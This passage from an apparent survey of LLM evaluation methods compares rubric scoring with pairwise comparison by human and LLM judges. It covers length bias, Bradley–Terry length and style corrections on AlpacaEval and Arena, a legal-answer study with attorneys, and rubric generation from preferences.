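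With many comparisons, it takes fewer judgments to show each pair once, in random order, than to show it in both orders. The position effect *p* is then estimated as an extra parameter in the Bradley–Terry model. Arena uses a term of this kind for its mid-chat votes. Neither method corrects for length or tone, because those stay the same when an answer changes position.

Asking the judge to explain its choice isn't a reliable safeguard. In *PRIMEAPE*, explanations slightly raised agreement with people when the judge assessed all five criteria in one request, but lowered it when each criterion had a separate request. The explanations also tended to support the judge's verdict when it was wrong. When the judge and annotator disagreed, people who read only the explanation could identify the judge's verdict in 87% of cases and the annotator's in 2%.

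### Longer answers, for models and for people

Mikhailov and colleagues compared the judges with human annotators who had seen the same pairs, because the longer answer may also be the better one. The judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and the annotators 60.2%. Ten of the 12 judges chose it more often than the annotators did.

The average gap of 4.7 points is modest, but it grows with the difference in length. For overall quality, there was practically no gap (−0.2 points) when the lengths differed by less than a quarter. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, judges chose the longer one 9.1 points more often than people did. The gap was also wider for naturalness (6.5 points) than for relevance (1.4), which suggests that length affects judges more when there is less for them to check.

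Human voters on chat sites also seem to prefer longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking built from votes in the company's own chat application, where users occasionally choose between an answer from their current model and one from a challenger. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the alternative won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Two thousand tokens is perhaps 1,500 words, so the two answers must often have differed in content too. Users also preferred answers that had more formatting and answers that took longer to arrive. Scale AI suggests that they took the wait as a sign of deeper thought.

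These voters were reading answers to their own questions, usually without stated criteria. In Benton and Gallacher's study, the examiners who compared school essays showed no more preference for length than the markers did. Training, familiarity with the mark scheme or the narrower range of lengths in an exam could each explain why the examiners differed from the voters.

LLM judges can also favor answers with citations, numbers and technical terms, even when the details are wrong, according to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024).

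### Taking length out of the ratings

A length correction adds one term to the Bradley–Terry model:

log odds that X beats Y = (x − y) + *c* × *d*

Here *d* is how much longer X is than Y, in standard deviations of the length differences across all pairs, and *c* is the advantage from one standard deviation of extra length. The program estimates *c* together with the strengths. The corrected ratings use only x and y, so they predict what would happen if both answers were the same length.

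Suppose X beats Y in 15 of 20 comparisons and is two standard deviations longer, and that *c*, estimated over many pairs, is 0.5. X's odds of winning are 3 to 1, so the log odds are 1.10. Length accounts for 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 of this. The remaining 0.10 corresponds to a corrected win rate of about 52%. On the Elo scale, X's lead drops from 191 points to 17.

The result depends heavily on *c*:

| Length coefficient *c* | Log odds left for X | Corrected win rate |
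|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 52% |
| 0.75 | −0.40 | 40% |

The correction also does not reduce the original uncertainty. With only 20 comparisons, the 95% interval for X's lead ran from 0.09 to 2.11. Subtracting 1.0 moves it to between −0.91 and 1.11, so even if *c* is exactly right, X's corrected win rate could be anywhere from 29% to 75%.

Votes on X and Y alone cannot determine *c*, because a lead of 1.10 with no length effect and a lead of 0.10 with a coefficient of 0.5 both fit the 15 wins perfectly. Telling them apart requires cases where the same two competitors meet at different lengths. Comparisons between models include such cases, because a model that is usually wordier than another will be briefer on some questions. A single answer has only one length, so anyone ranking answers to one question has to take the coefficient from other data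 and assume that it applies.

Length differences also need a sensible unit. A gap of 20 tokens is obvious between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but hard to notice between answers of 500 and 520. Arena divides the difference by the combined length, which gives 0.33 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, and puts the result on a common scale with its other style features. AlpacaEval, an automated test of chat models, instead divides the difference by its standard deviation and takes the hyperbolic tangent, a function that levels off at 1. One standard deviation counts as 0.76 and two as 0.96, so an answer already much longer than its rival gains little from growing further.

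### AlpacaEval and Arena

AlpacaEval made this kind of correction popular. An LLM judge compared each model's answers with those of a baseline model, and developers could raise a model's win rate just by making it write more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the correction. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on preference training that used the test, the corrected version fits a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the question, the model and the difference in length. It then averages the predicted preferences with the effect of length removed.

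Correcting AlpacaEval for length raised its rank correlation with Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. Arena didn't yet correct its own votes for length, and its voters probably liked long answers too. The correction likely improved agreement because the LLM judge had favored long answers even more than the voters did.

Arena followed in August 2024. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, added four terms to the model, for length and for the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The coefficient for length was 0.249, while the other three were between 0.019 and 0.031. At 0.249, if two models are equally strong, the one whose answer is a standard deviation longer wins 56% of the time. With the same coefficient, X in the example above would have a corrected win rate of 65%.

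Even an effect of that size changed the rankings, because many models had similar scores. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. In Scale AI's ranking a year later, correcting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th.

Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. In August 2025 it made the ranking without style control the default for search, because style affected those votes differently. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and how positive an answer sounds to the features that style control adjusts for, after newer models had become noticeably more expressive.

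### When the extra length is useful

The main objection to these corrections is that longer answers can contain more useful information. Suppose the voters in the worked example judged only useful information, and each extra standard deviation of length usually added information worth 0.5 in log odds. The program would still estimate a coefficient of 0.5 and cut X's win rate from 75% to 52%, even though X had earned all its wins on merit. Voters who simply preferred longer answers could produce the same votes, so no number of votes can show which explanation is true.

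*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) presents evidence that content partly explains why longer answers win. It divides a win rate into two parts: desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information in an answer, which does. The researchers asked models for brief answers, detailed answers, and answers with no instruction about length. The detailed ones won most often and the brief ones least. The objection predicts this order, but a bias toward length alone would also produce it.

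LMSYS concedes that its own correction for length may not fully separate length from quality. For example, setting out the steps in an answer to a reasoning question makes the answer longer and also more likely to be right.

Pairing answers of similar length avoids part of the problem. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* proposes a method called AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a reference answer in the same length range. This doesn't require estimating a coefficient, but it never compares a model that is good at long answers on equal terms with one that is good at short answers.

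An evaluator could also remove only the part of a judge's preference for length that exceeds that of careful readers. If an LLM judge's coefficient were 0.5 and the readers' were 0.3, the evaluator would subtract 0.2 for each standard deviation, and X would keep a win rate of 67%. *PRIMEAPE* similarly measures the gap between judges and people. The adjustment depends on the readers' judgment, so the chat users in Scale AI's data would be a poor choice if they were rewarding length for its own sake.

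Experiments can separate length from quality in a way that regression on existing votes can't. The padding test described earlier also works for pairwise choices, although *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* warns that rewording changes an answer's fluency and style too. Researchers can also design an experiment to break the usual link between length and quality, and one experiment with attorneys reversed it. Lin's exam results suggest that longer answers aren't always better, because the wordier model scored about the same as the concise one.

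## What happens when both methods judge the same answers

Yang and colleagues had 51 attorneys judge legal answers, sometimes with a rubric and sometimes in pairs. When pooled over all the attorneys, the pairwise choices ranked the answers almost exactly in the intended order, while the rubric scores were close to random. Other studies found no difference between the methods or found that scoring did better. Most of the conflict comes from how each study decided which answers were good, and from the length of the answers.

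### Thirty legal tasks at three levels

The tasks come from BigLaw Bench. Sixteen concern business transactions and 14 concern litigation. One task is to rewrite an indemnification clause in the client's favour, and another is to draft questions for potential jurors. Legal experts wrote a separate rubric for each task, and other experts reviewed it. Each rubric has between 2 and 26 criteria. Answers gain points for structure, style and substance, and lose points for faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material.

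Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. The prompt named six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance) and set all six to the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". Yang and colleagues generated 50 answers for each task and level, so that the result wouldn't depend on one unusually good or bad answer. They had considered other ways of varying quality, such as using models of different sizes. An attorney with over 30 years of experience reviewed the options and found that the prompted differences resembled those in junior lawyers' work.

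The levels were fairly close together. As a check, GPT-5.4 compared answers from neighbouring levels, and it preferred "excellent" to "good" in 69 of 100 pairs and "good" to "intermediate" in 67. This check may have slightly favoured pairwise comparison, because it confirmed in advance that a pairwise judge could tell the levels apart, but not that the rubrics could.

Eleven of the attorneys worked at two large US law firms, and 40 came through Snorkel AI, a data company. Their median experience was ten years. For each task, an attorney received three answers, one from each level, and either scored all three with the rubric or compared all three pairs, with no ties allowed. The method alternated from task to task, so nobody used both on the same task. About 17 attorneys used each method on each task, producing 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices in total.

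### Why the two measures look so different

| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, averaged over tasks | 0.908 | 0.150 | 0.758 (0.494 to 1.021) |
| Individual judgements that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% | 12.7 points (6.7 to 18.6) |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.74 minutes | |

For the rubric, an individual judgement means that an attorney scored one answer higher than another. Ties count as half.

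Comparison is nearly perfect and the rubrics are nearly useless by rank correlation, while in the second row comparison is moderately good and the rubrics are slightly better than a coin toss. Both rows describe the same judgements, but the rank correlation pools about 17 attorneys on each task before checking the order.

Pooling makes a modest advantage look very large. If 17 independent attorneys are each right 66.9% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time, but if each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority is right only about 64% of the time. The real results are close to these predictions. The pooled comparisons put two levels in the right order in 91% of cases, and the average rubric scores did so in 57%.

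The rank correlation then widens the gap further, because there are only three levels to rank. Without ties, the correlation for one task is 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −0.5 or −1 if the order is worse. Random orders average 0. A method that gets 57% of pairs right will therefore score close to 0, while one that gets 91% right will score close to 1.

With enough attorneys, the pairwise correlation would approach 1 even if each attorney favoured the higher level only 51% of the time, as long as their errors were independent. More rubric scores would bring each level's average closer to its true value under that rubric, but if the rubric gives "good" answers more points than "excellent" ones, more scoring would not correct the order. The rank correlation is therefore useful to someone who plans to pool many votes, but the 66.9% figure is more useful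 to someone who will rely on one or two experts. It means that an attorney's choice went against the intended order about one time in three.

Two attorneys who compared the same levels of the same task agreed 55.3% of the time. Two independent judges who each favour the higher level 66.9% of the time would agree in 0.669² + 0.331², or 55.7%, of cases, so the attorneys agreed no more often than would be expected from their general preference for the higher level. However, they usually saw different examples of each level, which would lower their agreement even if they had similar standards.

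Comparison was also faster, taking about 40% of the time of a rubric score. Part of the difference comes from the design, because an attorney who compares all three pairs of three answers sees each answer twice and has already done some of the reading by the second and third comparisons. Comparing new answers each time would take longer. The times also exclude 56 records of over 30 minutes and the work of writing the rubrics. Haste may have made the attorneys less accurate, since they favoured the higher level in 70.8% of comparisons in the slower half of the evaluations and 64.9% in the faster half.

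### Why the rubrics barely separated the levels

Yang and colleagues compared the scores of answers from two different levels on each criterion that awards points. About three-quarters of the scores were equal. Even between "excellent" and "intermediate", the better answer earned more points on a criterion in 14.1% of comparisons, the same in 75.4% and fewer in 10.5%. When the scores for these two levels differed, the better answer scored higher only 57% of the time.

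Some of these ties may be correct. In one task, which has a two-criterion rubric, the lawyer must identify the form a company has to file for a proxy statement when a proposal is contested. If an "intermediate" answer names the right form and an "excellent" one also discusses second-order effects, both may get full marks, but an attorney comparing them must still pick one. The rubric has missed something only if the client wanted that discussion.

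The length of the rubric may also matter. Rubric scores recovered the order better in litigation (a rank correlation of 0.429) than in transactional work (−0.094). Every litigation rubric had at least eight criteria, while half of the transactional ones had seven or fewer, and two answers are more likely to get the same score when there are fewer criteria. But the two kinds of legal work differ in many other ways, and there are only 30 tasks.

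Another possible reason is that the rubrics measured only part of what the prompts varied. Harvey explained the purpose of 84 criteria from five of the rubrics. Of these, 67 corresponded to one of the six qualities in the prompt, but most of the 67 concerned completeness, so a more decisive or nuanced answer could easily score no higher. But the prompts also varied completeness, and the rubrics should have detected at least that. Perhaps the "intermediate" answers already covered most of the points in the rubrics.

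Deductions had little effect on the attorneys' results. Leaving them out raised the share of tasks with the right order from 60% to 63% for "good" against "intermediate" and from 57% to 63% for "excellent" against "intermediate", and changed nothing for "excellent" against "good". With 30 tasks, that is a difference of one or two tasks. They mattered far more when GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics:

| Level | Points earned | Points deducted | Total |
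|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

The better answers earned more points but also lost more to deductions, so the "excellent" ones ended up last. Without deductions, GPT-5.4 scored "excellent" answers above "intermediate" ones on 83% of tasks, up from 37%, and above "good" ones on 57%, up from 23%.

This could mean GPT-5.4 was too quick to find fault. The rubrics deduct points for every occurrence of a fault, and a longer answer has more places to find one. But if the "excellent" answers contained more invented facts or irrelevant material, the deductions were fair and the intended order was partly wrong, since a prompt that asks for depth and decisiveness doesn't guarantee a better memo. A lawyer would have to check the individual deductions to determine which explanation is right.

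### Eight LLM judges

Yang and colleagues also gave the same tasks to eight LLM judges, and all eight followed the intended order more closely when they compared answers in pairs. The table shows how often the attorneys and five of the models favoured the higher level.

| Judge | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
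| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

A figure below 50% means that the scores favoured the lower level more often than the higher one.

Claude Opus 4.8 matched the intended order far more often than the attorneys did, but this isn't good evidence that it judges legal work better. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched that order even more often. Claude Opus 4.8 also belongs to the same model family as the model that wrote the answers, so the two may treat the same features as signs of "excellent" legal work.

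Surface features predicted the choices of some judges quite well. Yang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict each judge's choices from seven features, including word count, sentence length and the number of headings and list items. They scored its predictions on new tasks by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.50 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The AUC was 0.57 for GPT-5.4, 0.67 for the attorneys and 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini.

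GPT-5.4-mini's pairwise orderings agreed with the attorneys' more than those of the larger GPT-5.4 did, with rank correlations of 0.611 and 0.375 respectively. GPT-5.4-mini's judgments were also the most predictable from surface features, so some of this agreement may come from the attorneys favoring the same features. A developer who chose a judge for its agreement with the attorneys would then be choosing the one more influenced by surface features.

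Nagl objects that the prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real answers are good in some respects and weak in others. Yang and colleagues tested this by generating answers with mixed profiles, for example "excellent" in precision but "good" in completeness. GPT-5.4 judged 1,500 pairs in which one answer's profile was a full level higher on average. It favoured that answer in 58% of pairwise comparisons and 45% of rubric comparisons. This 13-point gap between the methods was about the same as for neighbouring levels in the original answers (a change of −3 points, with an interval from −9 to 3). Uniform quality levels therefore don't seem to explain the result, at least for this judge.

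Nagl also points out that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers, and that real answers differ in which legal issues they discuss. Rubrics are good at detecting that kind of difference, but three answers by the same model to the same prompt probably discuss much the same issues.

### When the weaker answer is the longer one

Yang and colleagues tested how much of the advantage depended on length by making the weaker answer the longer one, reversing the usual pattern. The win rate of the "excellent" answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, meaning the attorneys preferred the weaker answer more often than not.

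The two percentages allow a rough division of the original advantage. Let *q* be the number of percentage points the excellent answer gains from everything except length, and *l* the number that the longer answer gains from being longer:

- excellent answer longer: 50 + *q* + *l* = 70.3
- excellent answer shorter: 50 + *q* − *l* = 43.7

Adding the equations gives *q* = 7.0, and subtracting them gives *l* = 13.3. Length was associated with about two-thirds of the 20.3 points by which the excellent answers' original win rate exceeded 50%. At equal lengths, the excellent answer should win about 57% of the time.

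This calculation assumes that length helps the longer answer equally in both conditions and that the answers' other merits stay the same. The second assumption is doubtful because a longer answer may also have more substance. If the extra text gave the weaker answers substance worth 6 points, so that *q* fell from 10.0 to 4.0, an *l* of 10.3 would produce the same two win rates. Length by itself would then account for about half of the original advantage instead of two-thirds.

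The estimates are also imprecise. If each condition had 100 independent comparisons, the 95% interval for *q* would run from about 0 to 14 points. The interval for the real data is wide too, so the remaining advantage could be very small or about as large as the part associated with length.

Even so, most of the advantage that comparison had over the rubrics could have come from length. A win rate of 57% at equal lengths would be only about 3 points above the rubrics' 54.2%, compared with a gap of 12.7 points in the original test. The 3 points aren't a proper estimate of the difference, because the two figures come from different comparisons and the rubric scores may also have benefited from length.

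Pooling votes makes this worse. If each attorney picks the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, a majority vote of 17 attorneys will choose the weaker one about 70% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 90%. The same arithmetic that turned a win rate of 66.9% into a rank correlation of 0.908 would turn a modest preference for length into a ranking that looks reliable but is wrong.

Yang and colleagues seem to have added this experiment after the first version of the paper. They suggest that legal evaluations should use pairwise comparison by default and rubrics for cases that need a diagnosis, but they base this mainly on the original result. The later experiment is a good reason not to follow their suggestion when the answers have very different lengths.

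### Four law exams

*Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026) had a different outcome. It tested whether a language model could grade real exams in four subjects from leading US law schools. GPT-5's marks came closest to the professors' when it had the professor's rubric. Neither comparing scripts in pairs with the rubric in view nor scoring each element of the rubric separately improved on that. According to Nagl, the most detailed rubric gave the best results, though it didn't necessarily produce the most detailed output.

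The judge had the professor's rubric under both methods, whereas in *JudgmentBench* only the attorneys who scored answers used one.

The exam scripts were also easier to rank than the answers the attorneys read. The 205 scripts came from real students, who differ in which issues they notice and whether they know the law, while the attorneys read three versions of an answer by one model. The model's rubric grades already correlated with the professor's at .78 to .93. The top of that range left little room for improvement, because professors' own grades contain errors. When one professor regraded a question, the two sets of human grades were closer to each other than to the model's, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

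The professor's grade is not a neutral standard, however. A professor who writes a rubric and grades with it in mind will tend to reward what the rubric lists, so a judge that follows the same rubric should match those grades well, even if the grades miss some of what makes a legal analysis good. If pairwise comparison had rewarded qualities that the rubric left out, this test would have counted those judgments as errors.

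Nagl mentions two results that favour comparison. In one study, ranking essays in pairs worked better than scoring each one. In another, pairwise judges were harder to fool with phrases that raise an LLM judge's score when added to almost any answer.

### Scores that bunch together

Comparison can also do better because the scores are too similar to rank. Language models often use only a few of the numbers on a scale, so answers of slightly different quality can get the same score. A pairwise comparison can still separate them, although *The Coin Flip Judge?* showed that the winner may change from one run to the next.

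In a July 2026 benchmark of scientific hypotheses, rubric scores bunched near the top of the scale, and the two methods produced different rankings. When scores are bunched, small errors can determine the rubric ranking, so the difference in rankings doesn't show that the methods measure different qualities. Evaluators should check the spread of rubric scores before interpreting a disagreement.

The attorneys' rubric scores were spread widely over the possible range, so bunching doesn't explain their results. Little of the variation in their scores followed the intended levels.

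Bunched scores can also keep the right order and still be wrong. Take three answers that deserve 4, 6 and 8 out of 10:

| Deserved score | Direct score | Score derived from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 9.0 | 7.5 |

Both methods rank the answers perfectly, but the direct scores are off by 2.5 points on average and the derived scores by 0.3. The extra comparisons would therefore not help someone who only needs a ranking here. Huang and Zhou's study of conference papers suggests a similar difference, since comparison helped to place the scores but not to order the papers. Comparisons produce only relative strengths, so placing them on an absolute scale requires some answers with known scores.

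### The studies side by side

The table adds the earlier head-to-head results to the two legal studies.

| Study | Standard of quality | Written criteria | Differences between answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Level requested in the prompt | For scoring only | Small, and closely tied to length | Comparison ahead, much of it associated with length |
| Cope and colleagues | Professor's grade | For both | Those among real students | No gain from comparison |
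| Holmes and colleagues (history exams) | Marks on another paper | For both, but looser for comparison | Those among real students | No clear difference |
| Benton and Gallacher (English essays) | Other English results | For marking; the judges who compared already knew the exam | Those among real students | No difference once both methods had equally many judges |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Number of format rules broken | For both | From none to three broken rules | Scoring ahead when the worse answer sounded more assertive |
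| *Beyond Score Prediction* | Experts' preferences | For scoring only | Not set by design | Scoring ahead, 91.9% to 78.7% |
| *CriterAlign* | Human preferences | For both | Not set by design | Comparison ahead, 61.8% to 55.0% |

The method that more closely resembles the standard (comparison for preferences, scoring for grades) doesn't always predict it better. Comparison did predict people's preferences between pieces of code better in *CriterAlign*, but in *Beyond Score Prediction* the rubric predicted experts' preferences between pieces of feedback better than direct comparison did. The experts' reasons may have been easier to put in a checklist than those of the people choosing code.

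A standard can favour the method that helped to create it. Grades given by a professor with a rubric in mind favour that rubric. Quality levels checked by a researcher with a pairwise judge favour pairwise judging, though probably only a little. Marks on another exam paper are fairer to both methods, and the two exam studies that used such marks found little or no difference between the methods.

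### Which explanations survive

Yang and colleagues suggest two reasons why comparison succeeds. One is Thurstone's idea that people find it easier to compare two things than to score one. The exam studies are evidence against this as a general rule, since the advantage of comparing school essays largely disappeared when marking used as many judges. Cope and colleagues found no benefit for an LLM judge either. *CriterAlign* is the best evidence in the table for Thurstone's idea, because comparison did better there when both methods used written criteria. Seeing two answers at once may help with only some kinds of work.

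The other suggestion is that experienced lawyers recognise qualities, such as persuasive force or good strategic judgement, that a rubric can't list. If so, the most experienced attorneys should have recovered the intended order best. The results run the other way:

| Years of experience | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 74.6% | 64.9% |
| 4 to 7 | 74.3% | 55.5% |
| 8 to 11 | 67.5% | 55.5% |
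| 12 to 15 | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| 16 to 19 | 63.7% | 55.0% |
| 20 or more | 55.7% | 50.6% |

Attorneys with at least 20 years of experience chose the higher-level answer only slightly more often than chance. In these win rates, the advantage of comparison shrinks with experience, although Yang and colleagues describe it as more consistent among highly experienced attorneys. The trend is uncertain because the least experienced group had only three attorneys and the most experienced had only seven. Senior lawyers may be less impressed by length, or the "excellent" answers may have lacked the qualities they value. In either case, the data give little support to the idea that comparison brought out the attorneys' unwritten expertise.

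Length is the explanation with the most direct support, because the majority preference reversed when Yang and colleagues changed it experimentally. This explanation also fits the finding by Tripathi and colleagues that an assertive tone swayed the same judges much more when they compared answers in pairs than when they scored them. It doesn't apply to every kind of comparison, since the examiners who compared school essays gave no more weight to length than those who marked them.

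How much the answers differ probably matters too. If one student finds the main legal issue and another misses it, both methods should put the first student ahead. When two answers have much the same substance, a rubric tends to produce ties, and a judge who must pick one has to rely on whatever difference remains. In *JudgmentBench*, such answers nearly always differed in length.

Length explains why the pairwise choices succeeded but not why the rubric scores failed. The rubrics may have been too coarse or badly targeted. The "excellent" answers were longer and should have met more criteria, but they met only slightly more. For GPT-5.4, deductions cancelled out the extra points. For the attorneys, the most likely cause is that most criteria covered things that all three answers contained. Harder rubrics, tested beforehand on sample answers from each level, might have separated the answers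 better. The result is therefore stronger evidence about these 30 rubrics than about rubrics in general.

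## Combining rubrics with pairwise comparison

Judges using a rubric often give two similar answers the same score, while judges comparing them without a rubric may simply pick the longer one. Researchers have tried to solve both problems by showing the judge a rubric during the comparison, by using comparisons to write new criteria, and by using each method for a different task.

### Comparing two answers with the rubric in view

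The prompt contains the question, the rubric and both answers under neutral labels. The judge can pick the better answer overall, which is cheap but leaves the weighting to the judge. The alternative is to go through the rubric one criterion at a time:

1. Ask which answer meets the criterion better, allow "equal", and ask for the passage that decided it.
2. If the criterion describes a mistake, ask which answer makes it.
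3. Swap the answers and ask again, treating conflicting verdicts as "equal".
4. In code, give the criterion's points to the answer that won it (or avoided the mistake), and compare the totals.

If the judge finds the two fever answers from earlier equal on warning signs and fluids, the long answer gets 2 points for explaining how to take a temperature and the short one gets 4 for not recommending aspirin. The short answer wins, as it did under separate scoring. But a judge who sees both may notice that the long answer lists six warning signs and the short one four, and give the long answer all 5 points for that criterion. The long answer then wins by 7 to 4, even though it recommends aspirin.

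The comparison picks up differences that a yes-or-no verdict misses, but it doesn't record how large they are. Awarding partial points for "slightly better" would help. Rubric-guided comparison, like any other kind, can't show whether both answers are bad, so it's better to check each answer separately for serious mistakes.

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues) tested the overall version on ten sets of answers with known preferences. GPT-4.1 mini wrote a rubric for each question, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose between the answers with and without the rubric.

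| Test | Without rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 13.2 | 42.5 |
| RewardBench 2, focus | 63.4 | 79.6 |
| InfoBench | 72.9 | 82.2 |
| HelpSteer3 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| RewardBench, ordinary chat | 89.6 | 79.6 |
| **Average of all ten** | **64.9** | **71.3** |

Nearly half of the average gain comes from the first row. Without it, the averages are 70.7 and 74.5. On ordinary chat, where the judge was already good, the rubric made it worse, perhaps because a generated list leaves out things that people like in a chat answer.

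Rubric-guided comparison produced a gain in *CriterAlign* but not in the law exams studied by Cope and colleagues. These results suggest that it helps most when the question contains explicit instructions that a judge might overlook.

### Turning a preference into a criterion

A preference between two answers can also show what a rubric is missing. Liu and colleagues give a language model a question, the preferred answer and the rejected one, and ask it for criteria that explain the difference. In one example, the task is to give the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you." The preferred answer negates "delighted", while the rejected one negates "hear". The model derives a rule from this pair (use the negative form) and two broader principles, one of which is to keep the sentence's structure and key components.

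The model then judges the same pair using only the new rubric, and the researchers discard the rubric if the verdict doesn't match the original preference. They use the remaining rubrics to train two small models, one that writes a rubric from the question alone and one that uses it to compare answers. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that did both jobs without this training averaged 57.7 on the ten tests. The trained pair averaged 70.1, compared with 61.7 for the best rival of similar size.

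Suppose two answers to the fever question both score 10/10, but a paediatrician prefers the first. The process would go like this:

1. **List the differences.** The first answer says that a baby under three months with a fever needs medical attention straight away. It is also 60 words longer.
2. **Write candidate criteria.** The first difference becomes "says that a fever in a baby under three months needs urgent medical attention", worth 4 points. The second might become "gives detailed advice".
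3. **Judge the pair again.** With the first candidate added, the scores are 14/14 and 10/14, which matches the preference.
4. **Test the criterion on other pairs**, including some in which the paediatrician preferred the shorter answer.

Step 4 matters because the criterion "gives detailed advice" would also pass step 3. Step 3 checks criteria against the original preference, so it can't remove one that merely describes a bias in that preference. *OpenRubrics* runs this risk because it used reward models, not people, to rank the answers to its science and medical questions.

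*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* applies the idea during reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge scores them, and a program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. At each step, the paper's method, OnlineRubrics, pairs eight answers from the current model with eight from a reference model, which is either the starting model or the version from the previous step. Another model, o3-mini, lists differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover, turns them into weighted criteria and removes duplicates. This adds about eight criteria to the human-written ones. Nobody first picks the better answer in each pair, so o3-mini also decides which differences are merits.

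That decision can go wrong, as the paper's own example shows. Two answers to a question about how to test for carbon dioxide say that the gas turns limewater milky. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the paper presents this as a merit that the rubric should reward. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so the new criterion would reward an error.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general questions for the AlpacaEval results below, and separately on expert science questions for the results on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test.

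| Source of the training criteria | AlpacaEval win rate | The same, corrected for length | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.0% | 28.2% | 34.7% |
| People | 46.4% | 28.0% | 36.2% |
| People, plus criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 33.6% |
| People, plus pairs with the starting model | 54.0% | 31.5% | 37.6% |
| People, plus pairs with the previous version | 55.0% | 30.4% | 38.1% |

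Adding criteria drawn from pairs of answers beat using human-written criteria alone in every column. But most of the improvement over the starting model disappears after the length correction. The human-written rubrics added 16 points to the raw win rate and nothing to the corrected one. The contribution of the pairing itself is also unclear, because the single answers all came from the reference model, so only the paired version showed o3-mini the habits that the current model was picking up.

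### Ranking by comparison and explaining by rubric

An evaluation can also use comparisons to decide which model is better and rubric scores to show why. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this with scientific writing in *Aligning Autoresearch*. They removed one section from a published paper and had a model write a replacement of similar length.

Neither method worked at first. Without a rubric, LLM judges preferred the model's version of a section to the published one in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writer and the judge. With a generated rubric, the model's version always scored higher. These rubrics listed the claims a section should convey, so sections that summarised the whole paper scored well.

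Li and colleagues then had a model revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the published sections scored higher. This assumes that the published version is better. With the new rubrics, the gap in scores between human and model writing was larger when the human paper was well written, which suggests that the rubrics measured more than authorship. However, a model had rated the papers' quality.

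After training Qwen3.5-27B on two rounds of such rubrics, the researchers compared its sections with the original model's, for their own papers and without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model 16 times out of 18. The rubric scores (with the human section at 10) help to explain this result:

| Rubrics | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 8.1 | 11.3 |
| Round 2 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
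| Round 3, not used in training | 8.4 | 9.6 |

The original model tended to write a short version of the whole paper. The readers noticed this fault, and it also appeared in the rubrics. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the readers had also designed the method. The 16 wins also come from a small sample, and the 95% interval for the win rate is roughly 65% to 99%.

### A length penalty computed in code

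Without a length limit, models in the same study wrote sections up to two or three times as long as the originals, which tended to raise their rubric scores. Li and colleagues therefore gave each task a target length and, in their rubric judging, kept length out of the judge's hands:

final score = rubric score × length penalty

The penalty is 1, meaning no reduction, for answers whose length is between 88% and 115% of the target. Outside that range it falls quadratically and reaches 0 after a further 20% of the target. For a 300-word target, answers of 264 to 345 words keep their full score, and answers of 204 or 405 words score 0.

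Two curves fit that description. If *x* is the fraction of the way from the edge of the range to zero, the score could be multiplied by (1 − *x*)² or by 1 − *x*². An answer of 375 words is halfway, so a rubric score of 8 would become 2 under the first curve and 6 under the second. Anyone copying the method has to choose between them, and the first lowers the score much more for small overruns.

Unlike a length correction in a Bradley–Terry model, this penalty doesn't require an estimate of how much judges prefer longer answers. The rubric score also remains separately visible. But the method needs a sensible target length, and a fixed target penalizes a useful extra paragraph as much as padding. Li and colleagues noticed that models spent a lot of their reasoning on counting words. Their results don't separate the penalty's effect from that of the length instruction.

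Code can also measure other surface features. In the story-writing part of the study, training on rubric scores alone raised the average sentence length from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human stories. Adding a computed reward for resembling human prose lowered it to 20, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2 out of 10.

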